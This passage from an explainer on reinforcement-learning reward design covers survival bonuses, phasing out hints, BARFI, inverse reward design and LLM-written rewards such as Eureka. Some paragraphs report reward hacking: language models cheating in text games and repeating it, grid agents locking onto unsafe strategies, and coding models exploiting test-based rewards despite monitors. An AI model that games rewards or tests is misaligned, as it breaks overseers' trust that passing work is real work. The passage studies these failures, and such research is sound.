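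Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents automatically by measuring how far an agent's choices differed from those of a trusted one. They scored each detector by how often it gave a bad agent a higher warning score than a good one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The highest score was 88.9 per cent, but every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, so they can't yet replace watching the agent play.

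The experiments show that abrupt failures can happen, but not how common they are, because the researchers chose the faults themselves. According to *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), a later paper by Joar Skalse and others (2022) defines a safe reward more strictly, calling a training reward unhackable only if increasing its expected value can never decrease the expected true reward. Potential-based shaping meets this standard for a fixed starting state, but a survival bonus large enough to make waiting worthwhile does not.

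*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five language models in text games with deliberately planted opportunities to cheat. Most models cheated more as the games became harder. When models kept a memory between games, those that had cheated tended to do it again.

### Phasing out a bonus

A designer who needs a bonus early in training can reduce it to zero later, so that the agent finishes by learning from the true objective. Similarly, Knox and colleagues suggest that a designer could start with a small collision penalty and gradually raise it to its true size, because a full penalty from the start may teach a poor driver not to move. They don't test this strategy.

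Phasing out a bonus removes the incentive for bad behaviour, but the agent still has to discover something better. Suppose an agent in the corridor has learned to wait in cell 9 for a survival bonus of 0.2, and the designer then removes it. For simplicity, the agent can only wait or step onto the flag, and each update replaces the old value estimate with the target. Its estimate of the value of waiting starts at 20 and falls by 1 per cent every time it waits.

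If the agent has stepped onto the flag before, its estimate for that move is 10.2, and it moves there after about 67 more waits. If it has never reached the flag, that estimate is still zero. The estimate for waiting shrinks but never reaches zero, so the agent keeps waiting until a random move takes it to the flag.

It is therefore better to phase out a bonus while the agent is still exploring and has plenty of training time left. The bonus also has to fall below the threshold, which is about 0.101 in this game. Reducing it from 0.2 to 0.11 doesn't change the best policy. If the agent learns from stored experience, its memory still contains the old bonuses, so the program has to store the reward terms separately and recalculate their sum with the current weights.

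A bad habit can outlast the reward that caused it, as with the walking agent that did the splits. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a related failure in small grid games. Because the models were competent from the start, they settled on a strategy that earned reward locally before they discovered the safe one. If phasing out a bonus doesn't change an agent's behaviour, the designer may have to train a new agent from scratch with the corrected reward.

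### Learning how much a hint is worth

Instead of adjusting weights by hand, a designer can have an algorithm learn them. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, start with a primary reward rₚ, which measures success, and an auxiliary reward rₐ, which contains the designer's hints. Their method, BARFI, trains the agent on a blend of the two:

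r(s, a) = φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s)rₚ(s, a) + φ₃(s)rₐ(s, a)

The first term is an extra reward that the algorithm learns, and φ₂ and φ₃ are weights that can vary by state. An inner loop trains a policy on the blend. An outer loop evaluates that policy on the primary reward alone and adjusts the blend to improve the result. The outer loop also learns the discount factor used in training and is biased toward a low one, which favours blends that reward a good action soon after the agent takes it. Without this bias, ignoring the hints could be an equally good solution.

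Gupta and colleagues first tested BARFI on a grid with a reward of 100 at the goal and a misleading bonus of 50 for entering the central square. BARFI learned to penalise entering the square, which removed the incentive to loop through it.

They also gave agents good and bad hints in Cart Pole and Mountain Car. The scores below use the primary reward, with a maximum of 500 in Cart Pole and about 1 in Mountain Car.

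| Method | Cart Pole, good hint | Cart Pole, bad hint | Mountain Car, good hint | Mountain Car, reward for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Hint added directly | 498.9 | 9.04 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Hint used as a potential | 8.98 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BARFI did almost as well as direct addition when the hint was good, and far better when the hint was bad. We can conclude little about ordinary potential-based shaping from the last row, because most of these potentials depended on the agent's action, and the 1999 theorem covers only potentials that depend on the state alone. If an agent repeats an action with a potential of c, it receives γc − c, which is slightly negative. So a hint that favours the right action becomes a small penalty for taking it, which may explain why the bad hint worked so well in Cart Pole.

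BARFI also worked when a weight was badly chosen. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, ordinary agents learned well with a standard penalty for effort. When the penalty was four times as large, only the agents that learned the blend made progress.

The method needs a trustworthy primary reward that the agent sometimes earns. If the agent never reaches the goal, the outer loop has no signal to guide it. If the primary reward is faulty, like the score in CoastRunners, the method will make the agent better at pursuing the wrong objective.

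*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses the second problem by treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. A designer usually has particular training situations in mind, so the reward may be unreliable in others. The method infers which objectives could have led someone to write that reward for those situations, then plans cautiously in new ones. Booth and colleagues' results support the method's assumption, since many participants wrote rewards that worked in the easy layouts but not in the hard ones.

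### Rewards written by language models

Eureka automates trial and error in reward design. A language model, GPT-4 in the main experiments, takes the simulator's source code and a description of the task, then writes 16 reward functions as programs. The system trains an agent on each, keeps the reward whose agent does best on a separate measure of success, and prompts the model to improve it. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each lasting five rounds. The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated robot tasks.

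This selection can remove rewards that make agents stall, quit or loop, but not if those agents score well on the measure of success. When Ma and colleagues had a person describe in words what was wrong with a running humanoid, the revised reward produced a slower but more stable runner. Most of the 20 people who compared it with the runner trained on the best automatic reward preferred the slower one.

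Lee and colleagues found a clearer example with a humanoid that had to push a package gently to a target. With Eureka's reward, it learned to throw the package, which counted as success. Their system, Reward Design Agent, divides the instruction into smaller tasks and uses a vision-language model to review videos of the agent's attempts. The model's comments guide the next version of the reward. The final policy trained with this system pushed the package as instructed. Lee and colleagues judged how well agents followed instructions partly by using another vision-language model to rate videos. The models used for design and judging both came from OpenAI, so they may miss some of the same mistakes.

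In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) did not use a numerical measure of success. Their system wrote rewards for the racing game, and a vision-language model chose the best agent by comparing pairs of videos and driving data. A person then commented on the chosen agent. The system produced agents competitive with GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent whose reward took experts a long time to design.

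To save training time, this system also checks new rewards against earlier preferences. A reward that matches P of N preferences scores (2P − N)/N, which ranges from −1 to 1, and only the highest-scoring rewards go on to training. The filter compares average reward per step because the driving clips vary in length. This suits a long race, but it would miss the effects of survival bonuses and time penalties in a game that can end early. Adding the same constant to every step shifts every clip's average equally, so the clips' ranking stays the same even when the constant makes waiting or quitting the best policy.

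*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six systems of this kind under equal conditions. Most performed similarly, and only four of the 30 design choices tested clearly helped. One was keeping the version of the agent that earned the most reward during training instead of the last version. Further rounds of revision brought diminishing returns, probably because most of the generated rewards were weighted sums and the models mainly adjusted the weights. This is much the same work that human designers do, so the models can make the same mistakes.

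On a set of humanoid tasks, high scores often did not reflect the behaviour the designers wanted. Nine of 67 trained agents earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Some flailed wildly when they should have walked or crawled. The researchers then wrote two simple scripts that scored about as well, one by hopping backwards and the other by rocking in place, which is a form of stalling. Because the fault lay in the benchmark's reward, a system that used that reward to choose between agents could select the same behaviour.

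Watching the agents did not reveal every problem either. One robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see in a video. Ratings of task completion correlated strongly with benchmark scores on simple manipulation tasks (0.78) but weakly on the care tasks (0.36). Two of the paper's authors did all the rating, but the excessive force doesn't depend on their judgement. Human and machine reviewers need measurements of anything important that a camera can't show.

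### The same problem in language-model training

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, compares the boat that circled for points with language models that exploit their training rewards. Some of these models receive a reward for each step of their reasoning. The survey cites evidence that adding up these rewards is a major cause of the exploitation, and that using the lowest future reward instead of the sum greatly reduces it. As with progress rewards in games, an agent can increase the sum by collecting more small rewards, but this can't raise the minimum. Making rewards more frequent does not seem to be enough to prevent exploitation. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compared coding models that earned a reward only for passing every test with models that earned part of it for each test passed. The second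 group started exploiting the reward slightly later, but the difference was not statistically significant, and both groups ended up exploiting it to about the same extent.
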